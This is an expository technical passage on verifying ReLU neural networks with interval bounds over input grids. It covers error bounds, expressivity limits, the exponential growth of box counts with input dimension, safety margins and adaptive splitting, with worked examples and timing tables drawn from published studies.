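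Training doesn't necessarily fix this. Mao and colleagues trained four-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They trained one network on the most damaging images an attack could produce by changing each pixel value by up to 2/255. It reached 81.2 percent accuracy, but its tightness was 0.001, so its intervals were about a thousand times too wide. Another network, trained on the interval bounds themselves, had a tightness of 0.803 but only 63.0 percent accuracy.

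These figures are for the limit of very small boxes, so they apply to a fine grid. Once a cell is small enough that no ReLU switches inside it, the network is linear there, and the true range and the interval both shrink in proportion to h. The excess width goes to zero, but the ratio between the two widths stays the same, so an interval that is a thousand times too wide on such a cell is still a thousand times too wide on a cell half the size.

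### Why γ usually overstates the error

Intervals are often much wider than the true range, and γh can be much larger than the width of the intervals. One reason is that each layer's infinity norm depends only on the row with the largest total, even if later layers give that row's neuron very little weight. The earlier example with hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(10x), and output weights 1 and 0.1, has norms 10 and 1.1, so γ is 11. But interval bounds on that network are exact when x is positive, so the excess width there is zero.

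We can change γ without changing the network's outputs or the interval bounds for any cell. ReLU(10x) equals 10 ReLU(x), so we can divide the second neuron's incoming weight by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10, which lowers γ from 11 to 2. Rescaling neurons this way is worthwhile before relying on γ.

γ also counts every neuron as active. A neuron that is inactive throughout a cell contributes no width at all, and the interval calculation takes this into account automatically. And the last step of the proof replaces the true range's width with zero, which is harmless for the example network but wasteful for one whose output really varies.

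So γ is a poor way to measure the error in a cell that has already been bounded. The width of the computed interval is also an upper limit on the excess, is never larger than γh, and requires no extra computation. The advantage of γ is that it provides a guarantee before any cell has been computed.

### Could a different network avoid the error?

The example network's error comes from its weights, not from the function it computes, because a network that always outputs 1 would compute the same function with no excess width. This raises the question of whether every function has some network for which interval bounds are tight.

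Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box match the function's true range to within that tolerance at each end. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes this result.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that if a ReLU network with one input gives the same value at two points, then the bounds computed for some interval strictly between those points include that value. The true outputs on that interval may never reach it, in which case the bounds are not exact.

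They apply this to a classifier for three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 should get negative outputs, and 0 should get a positive one. Suppose each label must hold all the way to the halfway marks at −1 and 1. The output must then be positive everywhere between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it is zero at both marks. By the theorem, some interval strictly between −1 and 1 has computed bounds that include zero. The output is positive throughout that interval, but interval bounds can't prove it. This is true of every ReLU network that classifies the points this way.

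The function 1 − |x| shows how this happens. It equals 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and it is at least 0.5 on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. But each ReLU ranges from 0 to 0.5 there, so the computed lower bound is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If we cut the interval at 0, one of the two ReLUs is zero on each half, and the bounds become exact.

The impossibility result concerns bounding a whole interval in one pass, so it doesn't conflict with the convergence of the grid method. On any closed interval where the output is positive, the output has a smallest value m, and cells narrower than m/γ are enough to prove it positive.

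Mirman and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain why provably robust classifiers are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. That seems doubtful, because their three-point argument works only if the regions touch. If there is any gap between them, the 2020 result shows that interval bounds can verify some network. Their second theorem doesn't require touching regions, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer. When nine or more points with alternating labels are spaced 2 apart, interval bounds cannot prove any such network correct within a distance of 0.5 of every point.

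Baader and colleagues later showed that every non-decreasing, continuous, piecewise linear function of one input has a ReLU network with exact interval bounds. With two inputs, we can find the exact range of max(x, y) on a box by evaluating it at two corners, but no ReLU network for max(x, y) gives exact bounds on every box, even with the tightest method that treats each ReLU separately.

These limits depend on the inputs being real numbers. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, prove that they disappear in floating-point arithmetic. For any function rounded to floating-point values, there is a network whose interval bounds are exact on every box with inputs between −1 and 1. This is possible because there are only finitely many floating-point inputs to fit. The result applies to networks built for this purpose and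 doesn't tighten the bounds on an already trained network.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) report in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that bounding several neurons jointly doesn't remove the limits over the real numbers either. They also find that such bounds can be made exact, either by adding carefully designed neurons to the network or by dividing the input region into convex pieces.

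## Why does the number of boxes grow exponentially with the number of inputs?

The grid has to divide the range of every input into segments, and each box combines one segment from every input. With 10 segments per input, one input gives 10 boxes, two give 100 and three give 1,000. Narrower boxes reduce the error, but for a given box width, each extra input multiplies the number of boxes by the same factor.

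### Counting the boxes

If the grid cuts input i into M_i segments, the number of boxes is

N = M₁ × M₂ × … × M_n

If every input has the same number of segments, M, then N = M^n.

With n inputs, an input box of side w has volume w^n and a cube of side h has volume h^n, so covering the box takes at least (w/h)^n cubes, however they are arranged. The uniform grid uses exactly that many when h divides w evenly.

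Xiang and colleagues give the number of boxes as ⌈1/2δ⌉^n, where δ is the radius, n is the number of inputs, and the brackets mean rounding up. They apply this formula to the box in which every input lies between −1 and 1. That box has sides of length 2, but the formula is right for a box with sides of length 1. It fits their first example, where two inputs run from 0 to 1 and a radius of 0.1 gives 5² = 25 boxes. The larger box needs ⌈1/δ⌉^n boxes, or 100 for two inputs at the same radius. The exponent is n in both formulas, but the difference between them grows with n. With ten inputs and a radius of 0.1, the printed formula gives a count 1,024 times too low for the larger box.

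Xiang and Johnson give the product of the M_i as an upper limit on N, because the method drops cells that don't overlap X. For some shapes of X, this can remove most of the cells. Suppose the inputs can't be negative and must add up to at most 1, and each has 10 segments between 0 and 1. With two inputs, this is the triangle from earlier, and the method keeps 64 of 100 cells. With five inputs it keeps 2,998 of 100,000, and with ten it keeps 184,746 of 10 billion. For a fixed number of segments, the number of cells kept grows only polynomially with n. However, the published algorithm still lists all 10 billion cells and checks each one, so a program would have to generate the useful cells directly to get the full benefit. The usual input sets for collision avoidance and image classification are boxes, so the method can't drop any cells.

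### From a tolerance to a number of boxes

The error theorem limits the excess width in a cell of width h to γh. To guarantee an excess width of at most τ, we need h to be at most τ/γ. An input box of side w then needs γw/τ segments per input, rounded up, so

N = ⌈γw/τ⌉^n

Many networks need fewer boxes than this because γ usually overstates the error, but the example network needs all of them. Its γ is 2 and its excess width is exactly 2h in every cell, so a tolerance of 0.1 on the unit box requires cells 0.05 wide, or 20 segments per input.

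If γw is no larger than τ, a single box is enough for any number of inputs. Dividing the region matters when the input ranges are wide, and it is practical when there are few inputs. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) recommends it particularly for large, low-dimensional input sets.

If we fix the resolution M at two or more segments per input, the number of boxes N grows exponentially with the number of inputs n. If we instead fix the number of inputs and refine the grid, N grows only polynomially with M, as M² for two inputs and M⁵ for five. Researchers call the exponential growth with n the curse of dimensionality.

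Halving the cell width multiplies N by 2^n, which is 4 for two inputs, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. In the example network with ten inputs, the excess width is twice the average side of the cell. Halving the first input's segments doubles the number of boxes but shortens only one side in ten, so the excess width falls by just 5 percent. The excess width halves only once we have done the same for all ten inputs, which multiplies the number of boxes by 1,024.

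*BernBRS* (2026), a tool that works backwards from a set of outputs to the inputs that produce them, uses a similar calculation. When a network's weights are dense, each of n inputs accounts for roughly 1/n of the slack in a neuron's bounds. Splitting an input therefore tends to be better than splitting on a neuron when there are few inputs, and worse when there are many.

The size of the network affects N through γ. If an extra layer doubles γ, the formula gives 2^n times as many boxes. Adding inputs can also raise γ, because a first-layer neuron that takes all n inputs has n weights in its row sum. If each weight is about 1/√n in size, as is common at the start of training, the sum grows like √n. The number of segments per input then grows too, so N grows faster than exponentially. The example network avoids this because each hidden neuron takes only one input.

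### How long the example network would take

The table gives the number of boxes for the example network on the unit box at τ = 0.1, with 20 segments per input. The times assume one microsecond per box.

| Inputs | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 microseconds |
| 2 | 400 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | 64 million | 64 seconds |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 119 days |
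| 15 | 3.3 × 10^19 | 1 million years |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.3 trillion years |
| 784 | about 10^1020 | over 10^1006 years |

A microsecond per cell is a reasonable round figure. An ACAS Xu network needs 26,000 multiplications per cell, so this rate requires 26 billion multiplications a second, which one modern processor can manage.

At this resolution, a grid for any of the 2026 competition's control benchmarks would have at most 64 million boxes. The smallest image benchmark has 784 inputs, one per pixel, so even splitting each input's range into two segments, the coarsest possible division, gives about 10^236 boxes.

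### Timings with two inputs

Xiang and colleagues timed the single-radius method on a box of side 1 and later timed interval bounds on a box of side 2. Both tests used small two-input networks.

| Segments per input | Boxes | Single radius | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 0.044 s | – |
| 10 | 100 | 0.053 s | 0.062 s |
| 20 | 400 | 0.086 s | 0.075 s |
| 30 | 900 | – | 0.143 s |
| 40 | 1,600 | 0.251 s | 0.251 s |
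| 50 | 2,500 | – | 0.383 s |

With two inputs, doubling the number of segments per input quadruples the number of boxes. The time rises more slowly at first. Increasing the number of boxes from 25 to 1,600, a factor of 64, multiplies the time by less than 6.

A fixed startup time explains most of this. The single-radius times are close to 0.041 seconds plus 0.13 milliseconds per box. With 25 boxes, the fixed part is more than 90 percent of the total time, so adding boxes barely changes the total. With 1,600 boxes, the fixed part is about a sixth, and from there the time grows almost in proportion to the number of boxes.

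The interval-bound times don't fit such a simple formula. From 900 boxes upwards, each extra box adds about 0.15 milliseconds. Extending that trend back to 100 boxes predicts about 0.02 seconds, but the measured time was 0.062 seconds, probably because the first run included one-off work such as loading and compiling the code.

Every run had two inputs, so these measurements don't test the growth with n. That growth follows from the number of boxes, which is 40ⁿ with 40 segments per input. At 0.13 milliseconds per box, five inputs would take 3.7 hours and ten would take about 43,000 years.

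### What faster hardware buys

Adding one input multiplies the work by M, so a computer that is S times faster can handle log S / log M more inputs in the same time. With M = 20 segments per input, a million-fold speed-up allows 6/1.301, or about 4.6, more inputs.

We could instead use the same speed-up to make the grid finer. A million times as many boxes would make each box about 16 times narrower with five inputs, 4 times narrower with ten, and less than 2 percent narrower with 784.

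Much of the speed-up available today comes from doing many calculations at once, which suits grid cells because each can be calculated independently. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, tested a toolbox that runs interval calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). Their test case was a vehicle with four state variables and a neural network controller. They divided each variable's range into one to six segments and timed how long an ordinary desktop computer took to calculate the vehicle's reachable states. Each time below covers a whole simulated journey, so it includes many evaluations of the network per box.

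| Boxes | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1⁴ = 1 | 0.011 s | 0.018 s |
| 2⁴ = 16 | 0.143 s | 0.021 s |
| 3⁴ = 81 | 0.627 s | 0.031 s |
| 4⁴ = 256 | 1.44 s | 0.049 s |
| 5⁴ = 625 | 4.60 s | 0.095 s |
| 6⁴ = 1,296 | 11.1 s | 0.198 s |

The GPU was slower than the CPU for a single box but 56 times faster for 1,296 boxes. Its running time rose by only 16 percent between 1 and 16 boxes, presumably because a small batch leaves most of the chip idle. Between 625 and 1,296 boxes, the running time roughly doubled along with the number of boxes, so the spare capacity had run out. Beyond that point, a GPU only divides the running time by a constant. With 20 segments per input, each additional input multiplies the number of boxes by 20, so a 56-fold speedup offsets only about 1.3 additional inputs.

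Larger chips can handle more inputs, and ten is feasible. A processor that performs 10^14 additions and multiplications a second could, at best, bound about two billion boxes a second for a network the size of ACAS Xu. At that rate, the 10^13 boxes for ten inputs would take an hour and a half instead of 119 days, but 15 inputs would still take 540 years.

Leading verifiers already use this kind of parallelism. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds thousands of subproblems at once by combining them into large matrix multiplications. Yet *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls scalability the central obstacle to verifying networks that control nonlinear systems.

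### Only the inputs that vary count

A network may have hundreds of inputs, even if only a few of them vary in the problem we are analyzing. A fixed input adds a constant to each first-layer neuron, so we can fold that constant into the biases and leave the input out of the grid. The exponent n is the number of inputs that vary.

In 2018, Xiang and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit network that read images of 20 by 20 pixels, so it had 400 inputs. They let only a 3 by 3 patch in the top left corner vary, by up to 0.5 in either direction, and checked whether any such change could alter the network's answer. Their procedure started with one box and cut a box in half whenever its output bounds overlapped the unsafe region. For an image of a 2, it took 512 bisections to prove that none of these changes could alter the network's answer.

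They report only that total, but 512 is 2^9, which suggests that the procedure ended up halving the range of each of the nine pixels once. Turning one box into 512 takes 511 bisections, so 512 may be the number of boxes. Halving the range of all 400 pixels once would give 2^400, or about 10^120, boxes.

The procedure then proved the same property for all 5,000 images in their set. This is a limited kind of robustness, since a corner patch covers about 2 percent of the image and digits are usually written near the middle. When they let a slightly larger 4 by 4 patch in the same corner vary, they found a change that made the network label the 2 as a 1. Proving robustness for a patch that size by halving each pixel's range once would take 2^16 = 65,536 boxes, 128 times as many as for the smaller patch.

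For some image problems, we can describe the relevant variation with a few numbers even though every pixel changes. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) does this for a controller that steers an aircraft on a runway using camera images. A second network, the generator, produces an image from the aircraft's state and a few extra numbers that account for other differences between images. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with only those few inputs. The paper uses this network to prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states.

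Using the generator to reduce n makes an otherwise impossible calculation feasible, but the guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. If the real camera captures something else, such as an unusual shadow, the proof doesn't apply. The method therefore includes a measure of how well the generator covers real images.

### Unequal inputs

The inputs that do vary needn't all have the same number of segments. Some affect the output bounds much more than others, and the grid can divide those more finely.

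To work out the best division, we need a version of the error theorem that treats each input separately. Take the absolute value of every weight and multiply the layers' matrices together. For one output, this gives a number g_i for each input i. In a ReLU network, the excess width of that output on a cell with sides h₁, …, h_n is at most

g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ + … + g_nh_n

We want the cells to be as large as possible while keeping this sum at or below τ. The volume of a cell is the product of its sides, and a product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so every input should contribute τ/n. If input i has a range of width w_i, it should get about n·g_i·w_i/τ segments. If this is less than one, we don't divide that input, and we share the rest of the tolerance among the others.

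Suppose the example network with five inputs computes a weighted average instead of a plain one, with 80 percent of the weight on the first input and 5 percent on each of the other four. Then g₁ is 1.6 and the others are 0.1. At τ = 0.1, equal division still needs 20 segments per input, or 3.2 million boxes. The best division gives the first input 80 segments and the others 5 each, or 80 × 5⁴ = 50,000 boxes. Both grids have an excess width of exactly 0.1, but the second has 1/64 as many boxes.

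The saving depends on how unequally the inputs influence the output, and it disappears when they all matter equally. The number of boxes still grows exponentially, because each additional input that needs at least two segments at least doubles the count. An input with so little influence that it needs only one segment adds no boxes.

Some tools choose which input to divide as they run. *FairQuant* (2024), which checks networks for unfair decisions, computes a smear value for each input by multiplying the output's gradient with respect to that input by the width of the input's range. It then halves the range of the input with the largest smear value. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) checks whether a network stays close to a known function. Its method moves the centre of a box along each input in turn to measure how much that input contributes to the error, then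 halves the range of only one input. It also handles each output separately, because an input that matters for one may not matter for another. In one example, a single box covers the whole region for an output that follows a linear function.

The smear value isn't always a good guide for plain interval bounds, because it measures how much the output changes, not how loose its bounds are. The example network's output never changes, so the smear value is zero for every input. But every input adds to the excess width, and the grid has to divide the range of every input.

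## What does a tolerance buy, and how fine must the grid be?

To prove a network safe, a grid only has to be fine enough to separate the network's outputs from the unsafe region. A coarse grid is enough if the two are far apart, but if they nearly touch, the grid may need more boxes than any computer can handle. Finding the exact range of the outputs can take many more boxes than proving the same network safe.

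### Input tolerance, output tolerance and safety margin

The input tolerance ε is the smallest cell width we allow. The output tolerance τ is the largest excess width we accept. The safety margin is the distance from the true reachable set to the unsafe region. We choose ε and τ, but the margin depends on the network and the specification, and we rarely know it in advance.

For a network that turns joint angles into positions, ε is an angle, while τ and the margin are distances. If the cells have width ε, the excess width is at most γε, so γ converts an angle into a distance. When ε is 0.01, this limit is 0.02 if γ is 2 and 10 if γ is 1,000, so a small ε doesn't by itself mean a precise result.

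Papers also use the letter ε for different things. In Xiang and colleagues' work from 2018 onwards, it is the cell width at which splitting stops. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) uses it for a gap between two bounds on the output. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for how much an attacker may change each input.

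Output tolerance can also be relative. Everett and colleagues measure error as the extra area of the enclosure divided by the area of the true set. This is convenient for comparing methods, but it doesn't determine whether a safety proof will succeed. The square around the small network's diagonal strip has 317 percent extra area, yet it is easily tight enough to prove that neither output exceeds 3.

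### When the margin is large enough

Suppose the specification sets a limit on one output. In any cell, the computed upper bound exceeds the true maximum by at most the excess width. So if the excess width in every cell is smaller than the margin, the grid proves the network safe.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) give an example small enough to check by hand in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. A network takes the distance x to an approaching aircraft, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y. The output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second and must not exceed 20. Both neurons are always active, so the output is x + 2y, which is at most 16, leaving a margin of 4.

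Interval bounds on the whole input box give an upper bound of 22, which is 6 too high, so the verdict is uncertain. Cutting the range of y in half lowers the bound to 20, which is 4 too high but just good enough. For this network γ is 10, so the general guarantee requires cells 0.4 wide, or 50 boxes, to limit the excess width to 4, although two boxes were enough.

Excess width is the wrong measure when the unsafe region depends on several outputs at once. For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and outputs x and 1 − x, and is unsafe if both outputs reach 0.9 at the same time. With a single cell, the interval for each output is exact, so the excess width is zero. But the output box is the whole unit square, which includes the unsafe corner.

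In such cases we can compare the margin with γh instead, because every point in the enclosure is within γh of a true output in each coordinate. Here γ is 1 and the margin is 0.4, so any cells narrower than 0.4 will work. Alternatively, Bunel and colleagues add layers that turn the whole specification into one number that is positive when the network is safe. The smallest value of that number is the margin, and excess width is again the right thing to measure.

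### Why thin margins are expensive

In the example network, whose true output is always 1, the computed upper bound is 1 + h. If outputs above 1.1 are unsafe, the margin is 0.1 and we need 10 segments per input. Lowering the threshold to 1.01 raises that to 100 segments, which with five inputs increases the number of boxes from 100,000 to 10 billion. In general, with n inputs, a margin ten times smaller requires 10^n times as many boxes.

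An output tolerance of 0.1 requires 20 segments per input for the same network, because excess width counts the slack at both ends of the interval. The safety proof with a margin of 0.1 depends on the slack at only one end, so it requires 10 segments per input. With ten inputs, halving the segments per input divides the number of boxes by 2^10, or 1,024.

Small margins are also hard for methods that don't use grids. Bunel and colleagues ran several such solvers on a network with ten inputs and four layers of 25 neurons, varying the margin. All of them took much longer when the margin was small, whether the property was true or false.

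### When the outputs touch the unsafe region

Now suppose that only outputs above 1 are unsafe. The example network is safe because it always outputs exactly 1, but its margin is zero. The upper bound 1 + h is above 1 for every grid, so no grid can prove the network safe. No counterexample exists either, so the verdict stays uncertain however fine the grid is. Safety with zero margin can be proved only when the bounds are exact where the output set touches the unsafe set. For example, interval bounds can always prove that the output of a ReLU is never negative.

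Zero margins arise in real problems. To prove that a controlled system is stable, engineers often use a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that must fall at every step until the system comes to rest. At the resting point the energy can't fall, so its change there is exactly zero. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) handles this by adding a small tolerance, and its example code uses an upper limit of 10⁻⁶ instead of zero.

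That makes the margin positive but tiny. Their example has two inputs, each with a range of 4. A uniform grid would need about 16 trillion boxes if its excess width equalled its cell width. The verifier they use, α,β-CROWN, computes tighter bounds and splits only the parts it hasn't settled.

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, instead let a near-violation count as an answer. Their tool, Charon, checks whether a classifier keeps the same label throughout a region, and it can stop when it finds an input within some small amount d of a violation. They prove that Charon always finishes with this tolerance.

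The same idea works for a grid if we express the specification as one number that is positive when the network is safe. Once every box's interval is at most d wide, each interval is either entirely positive or has no values above d. In the second case, the output at the centre of the box is within d of a violation. So the grid either proves safety or finds a near-violation, and its cells never need to be narrower than d/γ. But a safe network with a margin below d can fail the test, so a near-violation should have its own label and not count as "unsafe".

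### Fifteen boxes or sixty

In a small test by Xiang and colleagues, halving the cell width raised the number of boxes from 15 to 60 and changed the result from "uncertain" to "safe". The network had two inputs, one hidden layer of five tanh neurons and two outputs, with random weights. The first input ranged from −1 to 2 and the second from 0.4 to 0.6. The first output had to stay between −3.7 and −1.5.

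The weights are published, so we can calculate the margin. The true output runs from about −3.29 to −1.75, which is 0.25 below the upper limit and 0.41 above the lower one. With 15 boxes, the single-radius upper bound is about −1.35, which is 0.40 too high and exceeds the upper limit. With 60 boxes, it is about −1.57, which is 0.18 too high but within the limit.

Interval bounds also settle this case, without a finer grid. On the same 15 boxes, they give a range of about −3.53 to −1.66, which proves the network safe.

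### The robot arm

The robot-arm network has five hidden tanh neurons and a linear output layer. The grid failed to prove it safe with a radius of 0.05 but succeeded with 0.02. Xiang and colleagues don't give the number of boxes in their first paper, but we can calculate it from the range of the two joint angles, which each vary by 60 degrees, or about 1.047 radians. A radius of 0.05 makes each cell 0.1 wide, so each angle needs 11 segments and the grid has 11 × 11 = 121 boxes. A radius of 0.02 makes each cell 0.04 wide, so each angle needs 27 segments and the grid has 729 boxes. Their 2018 follow-up paper gives the same figure of 729.

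In 2020, Xiang and colleagues returned to the same arm, this time to find a tight range for its outputs. They set ε to 0.01 and reported 16,384 boxes for the uniform grid, which took 4.4 seconds. Dividing each angle's range directly into cells no wider than 0.01 would take 105 segments per angle, or 11,025 boxes. They probably halved each range until the cells were narrower than 0.01. Six halvings leave cells 0.016 wide, and seven leave cells 0.008 wide. Seven halvings give 2⁷ = 128 segments per angle, or 128 × 128 = 16,384 boxes.

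For this network and input region, the uniform grid had 729 boxes when the aim was to prove safety and 16,384, about 22 times as many, when the aim was a tight range. The safety proof needed fewer boxes because the margin is large. The 2020 range stays at least 1.84 away from every edge of the safe rectangle, so the true margin is at least that. Any comparison of methods on this arm therefore needs to specify the aim, especially since methods that split only where needed use far fewer boxes for both.

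### A working procedure

Since we don't know the margin in advance, it makes sense to start with a coarse grid and refine it:

1. Set a budget, such as a number of boxes or a time limit.
2. Search for a counterexample. If the search finds one, report "unsafe" and stop.
3. Bound the outputs for every box. If no output box overlaps the unsafe region, report "safe" and stop.
4. Otherwise, make the grid finer and go back to step 2. When the budget runs out, report "uncertain".

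ReluVal, a verifier by Wang and colleagues, uses much the same loop but splits boxes one at a time. It tests the middle of each box for violations and stops after a preset number of rounds.

Testing only the centres of boxes is a weak way to search for violations. In the small network from the start, y₂ exceeds 2.49 only in a sliver at one corner of the input square. A uniform grid needs 176 segments per input, or 30,976 boxes, before the centre of the corner box is in that sliver. But y₂ rises steadily from the middle of the square towards that corner, so following the gradient uphill finds a violation almost immediately. Anderson and colleagues run this kind of gradient search before each attempt at a proof. It can miss violations in more complicated networks, but splitting the region gives the search new starting points.

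If the aim is a range instead of a safety verdict, the same runs of the network can be used to decide when to stop refining the grid. Their outputs span an inner range, and the computed bounds give an outer one. The true range lies between the two, so once the outer range is at most τ wider than the inner one, it is also at most τ wider than the true range. This rule doesn't require knowing γ. Bunel and colleagues stop their search for a network's minimum output in a similar way.

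Comparing two rounds can also show whether another round is worthwhile. In the 15-box and 60-box test, halving the width of the cells lowered the upper bound from −1.35 to −1.57, a drop of 0.22. If the remaining error keeps halving, all further rounds together will lower the bound by about another 0.22, which puts the true maximum near −1.79. The actual value is −1.75. Such an estimate isn't proof, but if it lies well inside the unsafe region, time is better spent looking for a counterexample than refining the grid.

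### What the coarse rounds cost

Starting coarse wastes little work. If each round halves the cell width, it has 2^n times as many boxes as the one before. When the last round has N boxes, the total is

N + N/2^n + N/4^n + … < N × 2^n/(2^n − 1)

The earlier rounds therefore add at most 33 percent to the last round's computation for a network with two inputs, 3.2 percent for one with five and 0.1 percent for one with ten.

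The bigger risk is overshooting in the last round. If a problem with ten inputs needs 20 segments per input, halving the segment length each round goes from 16 segments to 32, which takes 110 times as many boxes as 20 would. Adding one segment per input at a time, from 1 up to 20, takes only 2.4 times as many boxes in total as the final grid alone. But with these smaller steps, the new cells don't fit inside the old ones, so a bound can occasionally get worse from one round to the next. Each round's bounds are still sound, so we can keep the best ones so far.

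Coarse rounds matter more in branch and bound, the method behind many leading verifiers. It splits each unsettled problem into two parts. A search that ends with N settled parts has also bounded N − 1 unsettled ones, so about half the work settles nothing. Ren and colleagues save some of that work by making several splits at once and skipping the steps in between. On 500 image-classification problems, this cut the average time by 17 to 30 percent, depending on the network.

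### What a budget can prove

We can also start from the budget and ask how thin a margin it can handle. A billion boxes take about 17 minutes at one microsecond each. For the example network on the unit box, with an upper limit on its output, the thinnest margin that a billion boxes can prove is one cell width:

| Inputs | Segments per input | Thinnest provable margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31,622 | 0.00003 |
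| 5 | 63 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.5 |

The box budget is enough for almost any margin that matters in practice when the network has two inputs, but with 20 inputs it allows only one cut per input. That lowers the upper bound from 2 to 1.5 when the true output is 1.

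## How much is saved by splitting only where it is needed?

In published tests on networks with two inputs, a uniform grid used 27 to 49 times as many boxes as methods that split a box only when its output bounds were too loose. The saving depends on how much of the input region gives outputs close to the relevant boundary, and for some networks there is no saving.

Splitting only where it is needed is an older idea than neural network verification. The Moore-Skelboe algorithm, which Skelboe published in 1974, uses interval arithmetic to find the minimum of a function over a box. It keeps a list of smaller boxes with bounds on the function over each, always splits the box with the lowest lower bound, and stops when that bound is close enough to a value the function takes. It therefore never splits a box whose lower bound is above the function's minimum. Xiang and colleagues said this algorithm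 inspired two adaptive schemes, one for proving safety and one for finding the range of the outputs.

### Splitting boxes that might be unsafe

The first scheme, from 2018, is specification-guided. Xiang and colleagues give it these steps:

1. Enclose the input set in one box, bound its outputs, and put the box on a list.
2. Take a box off the list. If its output box doesn't overlap the unsafe region, discard it, because it is safe.
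3. If the output box does overlap and the input box is wider than ε, cut the input box in half. Bound the outputs of both halves and add them to the list, leaving out any half that lies outside the input set.
4. If the output box overlaps and the input box is no wider than ε, stop and return "uncertain".
5. If the list runs out, return "safe".

The algorithm never runs the network at an actual input, so it can't return "unsafe". On an unsafe network it splits until some box reaches width ε and then returns "uncertain". Testing the centre of each box before splitting it, as ReluVal does, fixes this with little extra computation.

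When the algorithm proves a network safe, it ends with the same boxes whatever order it takes them from the list, because it has to split every box that overlaps the unsafe region. The order matters if the network is unsafe or time runs out.

### Splitting boxes that might widen the range

The second scheme, from 2020, is simulation-guided and is meant to find a tight output range when there is no unsafe region to guide the splitting. Xiang and colleagues first run the network on a sample of inputs and record the smallest box that contains the outputs. If the computed output box for an input box lies inside this sampled range, splitting that input box can't make the final range any tighter, so the scheme doesn't split it. It halves the other input boxes until they are no wider than ε.

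On the robot arm, with 1,000 samples and an ε of 0.01, splitting only where needed gave the same output range as a uniform grid, to all four decimal places that Xiang and colleagues report. We should expect this if both methods cut at the same points. Boxes whose output bounds still extend beyond the sampled range end up as small as the grid's cells. The larger boxes have output bounds inside the sampled range, and so do all the grid cells they contain, because the interval bounds for a box always contain those for any smaller box inside it.

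Random sampling limits how much this scheme can save. With 1,000 random samples, on average about 1/1,000 of the input region gives outputs above the highest sample, and another 1/1,000 gives outputs below the lowest (assuming the output isn't flat at its extremes). The scheme has to split both parts down to the smallest width, because even exact bounds there would extend beyond the sampled range. So for one output it uses, on average, at least 1/500 as many boxes as the uniform grid. With 128 segments per input, that is about 33 boxes for two inputs and 69 million for five. Searching for the extreme outputs by following the gradient, instead of sampling at random, would remove this limit.

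### Checking the box counts

| Test | Uniform grid | Adaptive scheme | Ratio of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, safety | 111,556 boxes, 294.37 s | 4,095 boxes, 21.45 s | 27 |
| Robot arm, safety | 729 boxes | 15 boxes, 0.27 s | 49 |
| Robot arm, range | 16,384 boxes, 4.43 s | 397 boxes, 0.14 s | 41 |

The random network had two inputs, each between −5 and 5, and five hidden layers of ten neurons. It was unsafe if both outputs reached 1. Xiang and colleagues set ε to 0.01 for the adaptive run, but the uniform grid had 111,556 boxes, which is 334², so each input was split into 334 segments about 0.03 wide. Cells 0.01 wide would have required a million boxes. Judging from the number of boxes, the two methods don't appear to have been run at equal cell width.

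It's unclear which method this favours. In the adaptive scheme, ε is only a lower limit on box size, and the boxes may never have become that small. The best comparison would use the coarsest uniform grid that proves the same network safe with the same bounds. Xiang and colleagues don't say whether 334 segments per input was the coarsest that worked.

In this test the adaptive scheme used 27 times fewer boxes than the uniform grid but was only 14 times faster. The 4,095 boxes are probably just the final ones. Including the boxes it split along the way, the scheme must have bounded 8,189, at 2.62 milliseconds each, almost the same as the uniform grid's 2.64. Splitting only where needed therefore reduced computation about 14-fold.

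In the robot-arm safety test, part of the saving from 729 boxes to 15 may come from better bounds, because the 15-box result used interval bounds and the 729 comes from Xiang and colleagues' first paper, which used the looser single-radius bounds. The range test is the fairest comparison of the three, because both methods had the same ε and reached the same answer. The adaptive scheme was 31 times faster in that test.

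### Splitting the worst box first

In 2020, Everett and colleagues changed the order in which the simulation-guided scheme splits its boxes. They describe the original as always splitting the newest box, so it can spend a long time on boxes that have little effect on the outer range. Their greedy version always splits the box whose outputs extend furthest beyond the sampled range. This rule is close to the one in the Moore-Skelboe algorithm.

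If both versions run until every box that sticks out has reached the same minimum width, they make the same splits. The greedy order helps when we stop early, because time has run out or the range is tight enough. For a single upper bound, it wastes no splits, because the bound can't fall until we split the box that sets it.

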